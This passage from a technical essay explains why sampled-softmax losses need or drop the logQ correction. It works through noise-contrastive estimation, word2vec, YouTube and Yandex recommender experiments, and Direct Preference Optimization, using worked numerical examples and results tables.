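| Full softmax | +0.167 | −0.133 | −0.033 |
| Ranking objective, one negative | +0.077 | −0.068 | −0.010 |

The rows clearly differ here, but both become zero when the model matches P.

At that point, the average downward push on C under the ranking loss is exactly 0.3, even with one negative. The ranking loss pushes each candidate down by the model's probability that it is the positive. If those probabilities are correct, the total push on C averages to the share of cases where C is the positive, which is 30%. Bengio and Sénécal's estimator, which leaves the observed answer out of its sample, gave only 0.1 with one draw.

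*Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* describes sampled softmax and noise-contrastive estimation as consistent only in the limit of many negatives, and finds that the binary objective has a bias that more negatives do not remove. These results concern the gap between the values of the sampled loss and the full softmax loss. Two losses can differ in value everywhere and still have the same minimizer, so the results are compatible with Ma and Collins's theorem. The gap may still affect training. In the paper's experiments on recommendation datasets, with 5 to 100 negatives, sampled softmax was consistently more stable than the binary objective.

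### Inputs with different partition functions

The discussion so far has covered only a single input. In a language model, the partition function Z(x) varies with the preceding text x, but the binary objective has only one γ for all inputs. Ma and Collins showed that the binary objective is consistent if the model can represent P with the same partition function for every input. The ranking objective doesn't need this condition, because it only compares candidates for the same input.

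The condition is hard to meet because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible two-word contexts, and each one adds an equation that the parameters have to satisfy. The direct solution is to learn a separate constant γ for every context. Mnih and Teh started from that idea when they brought the method to language modelling in 2012, but then set all the constants to zero. They reported that this worked well but didn't explain why.

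Ma and Collins give a small example in which the binary objective fails. It has two equally common inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two answers, y₁ and y₂. The true probability of y₁ is 1/4 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. The model has one score for the pair (x₁, y₁) and another shared by the other three pairs. It can match the true probabilities with exponentiated scores of 1 and 3, which give partition functions of 4 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

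With uniform negatives, the binary objective fits the exponentiated scores, after subtracting γ, to the true probabilities. The three pairs that share a score have true probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so their fitted value is the average, 7/12. The fitted value for the other pair is 1/4, which is correct. For x₁, the odds of y₁ over y₂ are then 3/7 instead of 1/3, so the model gives y₁ a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.25. K drops out of the calculation, so adding negatives doesn't change the error. The ranking objective recovers the correct odds of 1/3.

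### Tests on synthetic data and on text

Ma and Collins also generated data from a known softmax model with four features, 100 answers and 200 inputs, and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true distribution. The ranking objective approached the accuracy of maximum likelihood as K grew. K mattered less as the dataset grew, and a very small K seemed to be enough with many examples.

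Adding a separate constant for each input made the binary objective consistent again but left more parameters to estimate. Its error grew with the number of inputs, while the ranking objective's error did not. Without the extra constants, the binary objective's error was much higher, with a KL divergence from the true distribution of 0.19 for 100 inputs and 0.26 for 400. These runs used 16,000 examples and 32 negatives each.

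They then trained recurrent networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, using word frequency as Q. The table gives test perplexities. The last three rows add a penalty on the squared logarithm of the partition function Z(x), which pushes Z(x) towards 1 for every context.

| Training objective | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking, K = 200 | 113.8 | 83.2 | 79.3 |
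| Ranking, K = 1,600 | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary, K = 200 | 106.8 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Binary, K = 1,600 | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with penalty, K = 1,600 | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary with penalty, K = 1,600 | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, the binary objective did best, although it has the weaker guarantee. Ma and Collins infer that these networks are flexible enough to keep Z(x) roughly constant. The binary objective probably beat maximum likelihood, which is also consistent, because keeping Z(x) constant reduces overfitting. Adding only the penalty to maximum likelihood improved its result from 111.5 to 105.4 on the small network. With the penalty, ranking beat binary on the medium and large networks but not on the small one.

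The language-modelling results don't test the claim about small K. Even 200 negatives are 2% of a 10,000-word vocabulary, and 1,600 are 16%.

### What few negatives cost

With limited data, random negatives add error even to a consistent objective. Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculated this error for the binary objective when Q equals the data distribution and the model is already normalized. In large samples, the variance of the estimates is 1 + 1/K times that of maximum likelihood. One negative per positive doubles the variance, so matching the accuracy of maximum likelihood takes twice as much data, while ten negatives add only 10%.

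A poor match between Q and P makes this worse. In the three-answer example, suppose we estimate the log-odds of C over A from n observations. Maximum likelihood has a variance of (1/0.5 + 1/0.3)/n, which is 5.33/n. The binary objective adds (1/0.6 + 1/0.1)/(K · n), which is 11.67/(K · n), and most of that comes from C because Q rarely produces it. Matching the accuracy of maximum likelihood therefore takes 3.2 times as much data with one negative, 1.2 times as much with ten, and 1.02 times as much with a hundred. The ranking objective with one negative needs 3.6 times as much.

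For general models, Ma and Collins showed that the ranking and binary objectives both approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood as K grows. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks like 1/√K for ranking and 1/K for binary. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the binary objective is more efficient.

Hugger and Uhlmann (2024), in *Towards noise contrastive estimation with soft targets for conditional models*, report a toy experiment that seems to contradict this. The ranking objective estimated the parameters of a softmax model more accurately than maximum likelihood did, and its advantage grew as the classes overlapped more. They argue that maximum likelihood is less accurate because it treats each observed label as certain. But labels drawn from the true distribution average out to the right probabilities, and under standard conditions no method beats maximum likelihood in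 large samples. The difference therefore probably comes from limited data or the training procedure.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise using as many negatives as computation allows, drawn from a distribution that resembles the data, is easy to sample from and has a known formula for log Q. A frozen language model meets the last two requirements. Methods such as InfoNCA and NCA later applied both objectives to alignment.

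### When the model cannot represent the target

The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters gives exactly P. Suppose instead that the model in our example must give A and C the same score. It then can't match both 0.5 and 0.3, so the optimum of every objective only approximates P.

Maximum likelihood gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The ranking objective with one negative from Q gives 0.410, 0.179 and 0.410, underestimating B even though the model can match B's true probability. With one negative from a uniform distribution, it gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 again. When the model cannot match the target distribution, the choice of negatives therefore affects the optimum as well as the speed and noise of training, even with the correction. Adding negatives moves the optimum towards the maximum likelihood solution.

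The shift is small in this example, but it may not be in larger models. Real models are never exactly right, so the theorem is best read as ruling out one source of error. If corrected training goes wrong despite plenty of data, the cause is a limitation of the model or the optimization, not the use of sampled negatives alone.

### What word2vec learns without the correction

word2vec, the best-known use of these ideas, deliberately drops the correction. Developed at Google, the program learns a vector for every word so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained it to predict the words near a given word. The score s(x, y) is the inner product of a vector for the given word x and a second kind of vector for the nearby word y.

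They called their loss negative sampling. It is the binary objective with the raw score in place of the corrected one, and without γ or log K:

loss = −log σ(s(x, y⁺)) − Σᵢ log σ(−s(x, yᵢ))

Noise-contrastive estimation needs the numerical value of Q(y) for every sampled word, while word2vec's negative sampling needs only the samples. Mikolov and colleagues knew that this change gave up the connection to softmax probabilities, but they considered themselves free to simplify the loss as long as the word vectors stayed good.

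The classifier's correct odds are the same as before, P(y | x)/(K · Q(y)). Now the raw score has to supply them by itself, so at the optimum

s(x, y) = log [P(y | x)/Q(y)] − log K

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived this by treating each pair of words separately and setting the derivative of its loss to zero. When Q is each word's overall frequency, P(y | x)/Q(y) measures how much more often y appears near x than in general. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, a measure of word association that linguists had used since 1990. With the correction, the same derivation gives the log of the conditional probability, up to a constant.

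Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all words and also 5% of the words near "German". Its mutual information with "German" is zero. If "Lufthansa" makes up one word in a million overall but one in a thousand near "German", its mutual information is log 1,000, about 6.9. "Lufthansa" therefore scores higher than "the", even though "the" is 50 times as likely to appear near "German".

The same thing happens in the three-answer example if we treat the uncorrected scores as the inputs to a softmax:

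| Answer | Target P | P/Q | Probability from uncorrected training | Probability from corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.185 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.148 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.3 |

Without the correction, the model gives C two thirds of the probability and ranks it above A, the most common answer. C gains because Q rarely produces it as a negative. The outcome is the same for any K, even with unlimited data. An uncorrected ranking objective also gives this outcome, because the correct guesses depend only on ratios of P/Q.

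If the goal is P, this is a wrong optimum in the sense of the background section, but anyone who knows Q can recover P by adding log Q to the trained scores. Ma and Collins describe word2vec as a consistent method for a model whose true score is the inner product plus log Q.

In practice, the vectors only approximate mutual information. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with five negatives, the loss was 39.3% above the best possible value for vectors of 100 dimensions and 7.13% above it for 1,000 dimensions. Shorter vectors have to trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, and the loss puts more weight on errors for frequent pairs. Pairs that never occur together have a mutual information of minus infinity, but Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, note that representing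 them with a score of −5 adds almost nothing to the loss.

### Why word2vec changes the word frequencies

Mikolov and colleagues tried several sampling distributions. The best drew words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, and it outperformed both uniform sampling and sampling by frequency itself. Rare words appear among the negatives more often than they would if sampled by frequency. In the German example, sampling by frequency draws "the" 50,000 times as often as "Lufthansa", and the 3/4 power reduces that ratio to about 3,300.

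Such a change would affect only the efficiency of training if the objective were corrected and the model could represent the target. Without the correction, the learned score becomes the mutual information plus a quarter of the log of the word's overall frequency, up to a constant, so the lead of "Lufthansa" over "the" shrinks from 6.9 to 4.2.

Levy and colleagues argue that this helps because mutual information overrates rare words. A rare word that appears near another word even once often gets a high score, because its small frequency is in the denominator. They tested this on tables of mutual information computed from word counts, without sampling or a neural network. Using the same 3/4 power in the denominator improved performance by more than 3 points per task on average. This is good evidence that the power works by changing the target, since there was no sampled gradient for it to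 improve.

They also found that K, the number of negatives, has two effects in word2vec. A larger K improves the estimate of Q, but using K negatives also lowers every score by log K, and a model with limited capacity may fit the shifted scores better or worse.

Mikolov and colleagues compared the vectors on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?", answering each by adding and subtracting vectors. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on a billion words of news, with a vocabulary of 692,000. With five negatives, accuracy was 59% for the uncorrected loss and 53% for noise-contrastive estimation. Most of the advantage came from questions about meaning (54% against 45%) rather than grammar (63% against 60%). With fifteen negatives, the uncorrected loss's accuracy rose to 61%.

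One test on one corpus can't show exactly why the uncorrected vectors did better, but the result is plausible. To judge whether two words have similar meanings, it helps to know which words are unusually common near each of them. Finding "the" near them doesn't help much, because "the" is common near almost every word. A model that predicts the next word does need to know how common "the" is, and leaving out the correction removes that information.

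Some classification tasks are closer to the first case. Rawat, Menon and colleagues (2021) studied problems in which a few labels cover most of the examples, in *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces*. With equally weighted in-batch negatives, the loss does not approximate the full softmax, but it closely resembles losses designed to improve accuracy on rare labels. Whether to correct for Q therefore depends on whether the application needs P or a measure of what is distinctive about each input.

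## YouTube's video retrieval model and the logQ correction

A recommender that predicts what someone will watch next must account for how popular each video is, so it can't drop the correction as freely as word2vec did. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2019) applied the correction at YouTube in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*. Their system, Neural Deep Retrieval, picks candidates for each user from tens of millions of videos. In such systems, a slower model then ranks the few hundred or thousand candidates.

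### Two towers and a shared batch

Neural Deep Retrieval is a two-tower model. The user tower is a network that turns a user's history and current context into a vector, and the item tower is a network that turns a video's features into a vector of the same length. The score s(x, y) is the inner product of the two vectors. Because the item tower uses features of the content as well as the video's identity, the model can score a video that nobody has watched yet. The item vectors don't depend on the user, so engineers can compute them in advance and store them in an index. When a user arrives, the system runs the user tower once and searches the index for the items with the highest scores.

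The same structure lets the model use in-batch negatives with little extra computation. A batch of 2,048 examples contains 2,048 users, each paired with a video they watched. One pass per user and one per video produce all the vectors, and multiplying them gives a 2,048 by 2,048 table of scores. Each user's own video is the positive, and the other 2,047 videos in the batch are the negatives. Drawing 2,047 separate negatives for each user would take more than four million extra passes through the item tower.

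### Why popular videos are pushed down too often

Batches are made up of videos that users watched, so a video with 1% of all views fills about 1% of the places in every batch and acts as a negative for nearly every user. The sampling distribution Q therefore matches the videos' overall popularity.

Suppose a popular video gets 1% of all views and an obscure one gets one view in ten million. A user has a 2% chance of picking the popular video next and a one in 100,000 chance of picking the obscure one, so the user is 2,000 times as likely to pick the popular one. Uncorrected training ranks videos by P/Q, the user's chance of picking a video divided by its share of all views. This ratio is 2 for the popular video and 100 for the obscure one, so the obscure one ranks first.

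As in word2vec, the uncorrected score measures association. Cheng (2026) shows in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* that the optimal score under a full softmax is the pointwise mutual information of user and item plus the log of the item's popularity, up to a constant for each user. Uncorrected in-batch training learns only the mutual information. An earlier method that Cheng describes trains for mutual information and adds the log of current popularity when it serves recommendations. This also recovers P and lets popularity change without retraining the vectors.

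### The correction and its optimum

Yi and colleagues instead correct the scores during training. For every video in the batch, including the positive, they replace the score with

s(x, y) − log Q(y)

and apply an ordinary softmax to the results. In the example, the popular video's score rises by 4.6 and the obscure video's by 16.1. These bonuses account for how often each video turns up as a negative, so the raw scores no longer have to. The system then drops the correction and uses the raw scores to search the index.

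This is the ranking objective from the word2vec section, and Ma and Collins's theorem covers it. If the model is flexible enough, the objective's optimum is P for any number of negatives. Users in the same batch share negatives, which affects the variance of the gradient but not the optimum. The theorem requires each user's negatives to be random draws from Q, independent of that user's positive. A batch of viewers from one country, for instance, would draw its negatives from that country's popular videos, so a correction based on worldwide counts would be wrong.

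Khrylchenko and colleagues report that the correction has become standard in two-tower models at companies including Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou. Academic researchers have mostly overlooked it.

### Estimating popularity from a stream

The correction requires Q(y) for every video in the batch. With a fixed dataset, engineers can count how often each video appears. YouTube's training data arrives as a stream in which new videos appear and old ones lose their audience, so Yi and colleagues estimate the frequencies during training.

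Their method measures the gap between a video's appearances. A video that turns up in one batch out of 50, on average, has a probability of 1/50 of being in any given batch. For each video, the system stores the number of the last batch that contained it and a running estimate of the gap. When the video appears again, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the gap just observed:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · observed gap

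This is a step of gradient descent on the squared error of the estimate. The reciprocal of the gap gives a video's probability of appearing in a batch. If the video rarely appears twice in one batch, this probability is close to the batch size times Q. The factor of batch size adds the same constant to every corrected score, which doesn't change the softmax.

A smaller α makes the estimate less noisy but slower to adapt. With α = 0.01, the estimate for a rare video with stable popularity fluctuates by about 7% around the true gap, which changes the corrected score by only 0.07. If a video becomes popular and its gap falls from 10,000 batches to 100, the estimate is still about 165 batches after 500 further appearances.

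To avoid keeping a list of all videos, the method uses a hash function to assign each one to a slot in a fixed-size array. Two videos in the same slot look like a single, more frequent video, so the estimated gap is too short. Using several hash functions and keeping the largest estimate reduces this error, because two videos rarely share a slot under all of them.

Yi and colleagues found that the correction helped in offline experiments on two real-world datasets. In live tests, Neural Deep Retrieval improved YouTube's recommendations.

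### Mixed negatives for items that no batch contains

No correction works for an item whose sampling probability Q is zero. An item that nobody has chosen never enters a batch, so training never lowers its score. A two-tower model still computes a score for the item from its features, and that score can be high by accident.

*Mixed Negative Sampling for Learning Two-tower Neural Networks in Recommendations* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Google Play, where a model recommends apps to someone viewing another app. When trained with only in-batch negatives, the model retrieved quite a few irrelevant apps that few people use. Yang and colleagues added negatives drawn uniformly from the whole catalogue. Q then becomes a mixture of the popularity and uniform distributions, weighted by the number of negatives from each source, so every app has some chance of being a negative.

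They trained on 30 days of data and tested on the next day, repeating this for seven test days. The table shows Recall@K, the share of test cases in which the model's top K included the app the user installed next.

| Model | In-batch examples | Uniform negatives | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier production model | n/a | n/a | 0.428 | 0.835 |
| Two towers, in-batch only | 2,048 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.729 |
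| Two towers, mixed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.447 | 0.859 |
| Two towers, mixed | 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.478 | 0.894 |
| Two towers, mixed | 1,024 | 16,000 | 0.444 | 0.858 |

The second and third rows use the same total number of negatives, so the improvement between them comes from the source of the negatives. The earlier model also used 2,048 sampled negatives, but it lacked the features describing each app. In a two-week live test, in-batch negatives alone reduced installs of apps that people went on to use by 1.46% relative to the earlier model, and mixed negatives raised them by 1.54%.

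Increasing the number of uniform negatives from 8,192 to 16,000 made the results worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sampling distribution Q had become too close to uniform and too far from what users choose. Q affects the optimum of any model with limited capacity. Their loss also differs from YouTube's in a way that would make its optimum depend on Q even with unlimited capacity.

### Three treatments of the positive

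Yang and colleagues subtract log Q from the negatives' scores but not from the positive's. Blanc and Rendle do the same, and also divide the sum over the negatives by the number of draws. The reasoning for leaving the positive's score unchanged is that the positive is always present, so there is no sampling to correct for. Yi and colleagues correct the positive's score as well.

Khrylchenko and colleagues, who work at the Russian technology company Yandex, also object to treating the positive as a sample, but they take it out of the denominator altogether. They start from the gradient of the full softmax, writing s⁺ for the positive's score and p⁺ for its probability under the model. Moving the positive's own term out of the sum gives

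∇loss = −(1 − p⁺) ∇s⁺ + Σ p(y) ∇s(y), with the sum over every y except the positive

The probabilities left in the sum add up to 1 − p⁺. Dividing each of them by 1 − p⁺ turns them into a distribution over the negatives alone, p(y | y ≠ y⁺), and the factor comes out in front:

∇loss = (1 − p⁺) · [−∇s⁺ + Σ p(y | y ≠ y⁺) ∇s(y)]

So far this is exact. To estimate the sum in brackets, they draw n negatives from Q′, which is Q with the positive excluded, and apply the same self-normalized weights as Bengio and Sénécal. The result is the gradient of

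loss = −w · log [exp(s⁺) / Σᵢ exp(s(yᵢ))/Q′(yᵢ)]

where w is an estimate of 1 − p⁺ that training treats as a fixed number. If the model already gives the positive a probability of 0.9, the example counts for only a tenth as much as one with a probability near zero. This weight is essential. In the three-answer example, leaving it out would drive A's probability towards one even with unlimited negatives.

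Khrylchenko and colleagues estimate p⁺ from the same negatives, and their estimate has the same form as Blanc and Rendle's p′(y⁺). The gradient of the negative log of that estimate equals the gradient of Khrylchenko and colleagues' weighted loss. The two methods are therefore identical if both draw their negatives from Q′, and Blanc and Rendle's theorem about gradient bias applies to both.

### What each treatment converges to

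Khrylchenko and colleagues show that the gradients of all three losses approach that of the full softmax as the number of negatives, n, grows, so the choice of loss hardly matters when n is large. The losses can have very different optima when n is small.

Suppose a user is equally likely to pick either of two videos, X and Y, so P = (0.5, 0.5), and one negative per example is drawn from Q = (0.8, 0.2). When the negative is the same video as the positive, the loss is constant and the model learns nothing from the example. X is the positive and Y the negative with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the reverse has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. X is therefore the positive in 20% of the examples the model learns from.

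The model's odds of Y over X are r = exp(s(Y) − s(X)). If we correct both scores, the model's probability that X is the positive is 1/(1 + 4r). This must equal 0.2, so r = 1 and the model recovers (0.5, 0.5).

If we correct only the negative's score, the model gives the positive a probability of 1/(1 + 5r) when it is X and r/(r + 1.25) when it is Y. The average loss is lowest when

r² − 3.75r − 1 = 0

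which gives r = 4 and probabilities of (0.2, 0.8). Training without any correction gives the same answer here, so correcting the negative alone has achieved nothing. It fails because the denominator now depends on which video is the positive. At the optimum, the model gives X a probability of 0.05 when X is the positive and Y a probability of 0.76 when Y is. These don't add up to one, so they can't be the Bayes probabilities for a single guess. With ten negatives, Yang and colleagues' formula gives about (0.45, 0.55), which is much closer.

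Removing the positive gives the right answer in this example, but only because excluding one of two videos leaves a single possible negative and nothing to sample. The three-answer example is a better test. These are the optima with one negative per example:

| Treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No correction | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.667 |
| Correct only the negative | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.765 |
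| Remove the positive and weight the loss | 0.337 | 0.119 | 0.544 |
| Correct both | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Correcting only the negative's score does even worse here than no correction. The weighted loss does clearly better than either, reaching 0.49, 0.19 and 0.32 with ten negatives. Correcting both scores is the only method that gives the target exactly.

Khrylchenko and colleagues write that the standard correction introduces a systematic bias because the positive was not sampled from Q. Its gradient is indeed a biased estimate of the full softmax gradient, but the standard loss still has the right optimum, P. Their loss is closer in form to the full softmax, but its optimum is not P when the number of negatives is fixed.

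### Discarding repeats

Many implementations discard any negative that is the same item as the positive, because pushing an item up and down in the same step seems wrong. This changes the sampling distribution from Q to Q′, which multiplies every other item's probability by 1/(1 − Q(y⁺)). For a positive that makes up 1% of the data, the increase is about 1%. Khrylchenko and colleagues used Q in place of Q′ in their production system and saw negligible differences.

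The change matters more for a small catalogue. Suppose we redraw the negative in the two-video example until it differs from the positive, but keep the standard correction with Q = (0.8, 0.2). X is now the positive in half of the informative examples instead of a fifth. The model has to satisfy 1/(1 + 4r) = 0.5, so r = 1/4, and it learns (0.8, 0.2). Discarding repeats has made a correct method favour the popular video. Discarding them is safe only when no single item has much of the probability.

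### Tests at Yandex and on public data

The clearest measurement of the correction in a working system comes from Yandex's music streaming service, where Khrylchenko and colleagues trained models on more than 300 billion interactions collected over a year. Each training step used 16,384 negatives, half taken from the batch and half sampled uniformly. They tested whether each model could find the tracks that users played the next day (consumption) and those they responded to positively in other ways (engagement).

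| Correction | Consumption, Recall@10 | @100 | @1000 | Engagement, Recall@10 | @100 | @1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.313 | 0.028 | 0.099 | 0.299 |
| Standard | 0.076 | 0.114 | 0.431 | 0.030 | 0.121 | 0.404 |
| Refined | 0.070 | 0.116 | 0.462 | 0.028 | 0.122 | 0.435 |

"Standard" corrects both scores, and "refined" is the weighted loss. For the top 1,000, the standard correction raised recall on consumption from 0.313 to 0.431, and the refinement raised it to 0.462. For the top 10, however, the standard correction did best on both measures. Yandex cares mainly about the longer list, because another model chooses from it, but the standard correction would be better for a service that showed the top 10 directly.

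Khrylchenko and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It is possibly because the two losses give rare tracks different weights. Suppose the model gives two tracks the same probability, one in a thousand, but Q is one in 10,000 for the common track and one in ten million for the rare one. When the rare track is the positive, the standard correction multiplies its score by a factor so large that it takes up about 38% of the denominator, even among 16,384 negatives. This shrinks the gradient for that example to 62% of its full size, while the common track keeps over 99%. Under the refined loss, both keep 99.9%. A model that can't fit everything would therefore put more of its capacity into rare tracks under the refined loss, and those tracks are more likely to appear somewhere in a list of 1,000 than near the top.

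Results on public data are less consistent. Khrylchenko and colleagues trained SASRec, a widely used model of user histories, on MovieLens film ratings and data from the games store Steam, with 256 negatives per example. They tested it once by holding out each user's last interaction and once by holding out the most recent interactions across all users. The table shows Recall@20, averaged over five runs.

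| Negatives and correction | MovieLens, last item | Steam, last item | MovieLens, by time | Steam, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch, none | 0.384 | 0.095 | 0.248 | 0.099 |
| In-batch, standard | 0.389 | 0.170 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| In-batch, refined | 0.395 | 0.169 | 0.277 | 0.159 |
| Mixed, none | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.251 | 0.139 |
| Mixed, standard | 0.389 | 0.169 | 0.280 | 0.149 |
| Mixed, refined | 0.394 | 0.173 | 0.279 | 0.161 |
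| Uniform | 0.389 | 0.184 | 0.261 | 0.177 |
| Full softmax | 0.391 | 0.186 | 0.264 | 0.169 |

Correcting in-batch negatives improved the results in every column, and on Steam it raised recall by half or more. Refining the standard correction made a much smaller difference, and in two columns the refined version did worse.

The full softmax was best in only one of the four tests, even though it has the intended optimum and no sampling error. Uniform negatives beat it on Steam when the data were split by time, and corrected in-batch negatives beat it in both MovieLens tests. Its theoretical advantage is in the likelihood of the training distribution, but the tests measured Recall@20, and future interactions don't follow quite the same distribution as past ones. A sampled loss can also fit the training data less closely, which may help on datasets this small.

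Comparisons that change more than the loss are harder to interpret. *Keeping the Index Open*, a 2026 study of models that serve both search and recommendation, reports that Recall@20 on a news dataset rose from 0.183 to 0.282 when the full softmax replaced an uncorrected loss with 96 mixed negatives. But the new model also scored items by inner product instead of cosine similarity and learned a separate bias for each item. That bias can represent popularity directly, so the whole gain can't be attributed to removing the sampling.

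### In-batch negatives without a softmax

Some two-tower models use a loss that scores each user-item pair separately, as word2vec's does. Liu, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Examining the Bias of In-Batch Sampling in Similarity Learning with Two-Tower Models*, worked out how in-batch negatives affect these losses. They did not cover the softmax because they had already proved that its sampled estimators must be biased.

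The intended objective covers every possible user-item pair and weights them all equally. Pairs that occur in the data have the label 1, and all others have the label 0. In-batch sampling draws B observed pairs, combines all their users with all their items, and labels every new combination 0.

Suppose a user has n_u observed items, an item has n_v observed users, and the data contain N observed pairs. A user with many items enters more batches, and so does an item with many users. Liu and colleagues show that, relative to a weight of 1 for pushing an observed pair up, the average weight for pushing an unobserved pair down is

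(B − 1)/(N − 1) · n_u · n_v

For an observed pair, n_u · n_v − 1 replaces n_u · n_v. Three familiar complaints about in-batch negatives follow from this expression: they push popular pairs down too hard, they sometimes label observed pairs 0, and their results depend on the batch size. On MovieLens, n_u · n_v averages about 12,600. Even in the smallest batches tested, with roughly 1,600 observed pairs, the average pair was pushed down about 40 times as hard as under the full objective.

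With a logistic loss, the best score for an observed pair is the log of the ratio of the upward weight to the downward weight, which is approximately log [N/(n_u · n_v)] − log(B − 1). This has the same form as word2vec's solution, the pointwise mutual information minus the log of the number of negatives.

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues divide each downward term by n_u · n_v, rescale for the batch size, and subtract the terms for observed pairs that were labelled 0. The logQ correction divides only by the item's frequency, because a softmax compares items for one user at a time and the user's own activity cancels. With a softmax, other items that the user liked can also stay among the negatives, because they share the user's probability and their upward and downward pushes balance over the whole dataset. In the table of 0s and 1s, labelling an observed pair 0 is an error, so its term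 has to be subtracted.

They tested the losses on MovieLens and on EUR-Lex, a collection of legal texts with subject labels, using simple linear towers and learning rates small enough to keep training stable. Losses that kept the popularity weights always did worse than the matching losses without them, especially on MovieLens, where popular pairs are far more common. The unbiased loss gave nearly the same precision at every batch size, but a version with an additional, tuned weight on the negatives did better. Treating all unobserved pairs as equally strong negatives is therefore not the best objective for these tasks, even when training estimates it without bias.

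### What the correction needs

The logQ correction requires a value of Q for every candidate, including the positive, and these values must match the sampler used in training. If the correction uses an estimate Q̂ instead, the standard loss converges to probabilities proportional to P · Q̂/Q. In the three-answer example, if the estimate for C is 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because C shares a slot in a hash table with another item, the model learns probabilities of 0.38, 0.15 and 0.46 instead of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor has no effect because the factor cancels.

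The public experiments with mixed negatives have this kind of mismatch. Khrylchenko and colleagues sampled half of the negatives uniformly but computed log Q from item frequencies alone. Q̂/Q is therefore about 0.18 for an item with a tenth of the average frequency and nearly 2 for one with 100 times the average. At the optimum of the standard loss, the rare item's odds against the popular one would be about 11 times too low.

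For uniform negatives, Q is known in advance. For in-batch negatives, engineers can count how often each item appears, or keep approximate counts in a compact table, such as the count-min sketch in Yandex's production system. Counting works because the same videos and songs recur. Long written responses almost never repeat word for word, so Q has to come from the model that generated them, which can compute the probability of its own output.

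## Direct Preference Optimization: pairs that are judged after sampling

Rafailov and colleagues designed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for judged pairs, in which the preferred of two sampled responses becomes the positive. These pairs don't need the logQ correction, and adding it would be harmful.

### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of how people choose between two things. Each response has a reward r, and the odds that a person prefers response a to response b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). The probability is σ(r(a) − r(b)), with the same σ as in noise-contrastive estimation. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reward advantage of 1 gives a win rate of 73%.

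If we substitute the background section's formula for the reward, log Z(x) cancels, which leaves

P(a beats b) = σ( β · log[π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] − β · log[π*(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)] )

DPO puts the trained model π_θ in place of π* and fits it by maximum likelihood. For a pair in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to this result:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

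The DPO loss contains no sum over responses, so a randomly drawn pair gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, and Lin and colleagues' theorem about sampled softmax does not apply.

Each step pushes log π_θ(y⁺) up and log π_θ(y⁻) down with equal weight. That weight is β times the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking, so pairs the model already ranks correctly with high confidence have little effect. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, removing this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

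Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If we add the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, people's preferences stay the same. The optimal model also stays the same, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z(x). DPO therefore doesn't need the information that comparisons leave out.

### Why the sampling distribution drops out

In the three-answer example, let β = 1 and let Q be the reference model. For π* to equal the target P, the exponentiated rewards must be proportional to P/Q, which gives 5, 4 and 18 for A, B and C. Judges therefore prefer C to A in 78% of comparisons (odds of 18 to 5).

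Now take any two answers a and b. Let w be the share of the data in which they meet, p the share of those meetings that a wins, and q the model's prediction of p. This pair contributes the following to the average loss:

w · [ −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q) ]

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO objective in this form for any way of sampling the two responses. The sampler affects only the weights w, outside the brackets. The expression in brackets is lowest when q = p, and π* achieves this for every pair because its implicit rewards differ from the true ones only by a constant. The total is therefore lowest at π* for any set of weights.

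If the sampler produces C twice as often, C both wins and loses about twice as many comparisons against A, so its win rate stays at 78%. In word2vec, drawing C as a negative twice as often would double only the updates that lower its score.

DPO subtracts β · log π_ref from each score because of the KL penalty. This term resembles a logQ correction, but it stays the same when the pairs come from a different model. If an engineer also subtracted log Q during training, the optimum would be proportional to P · Q, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08 instead of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

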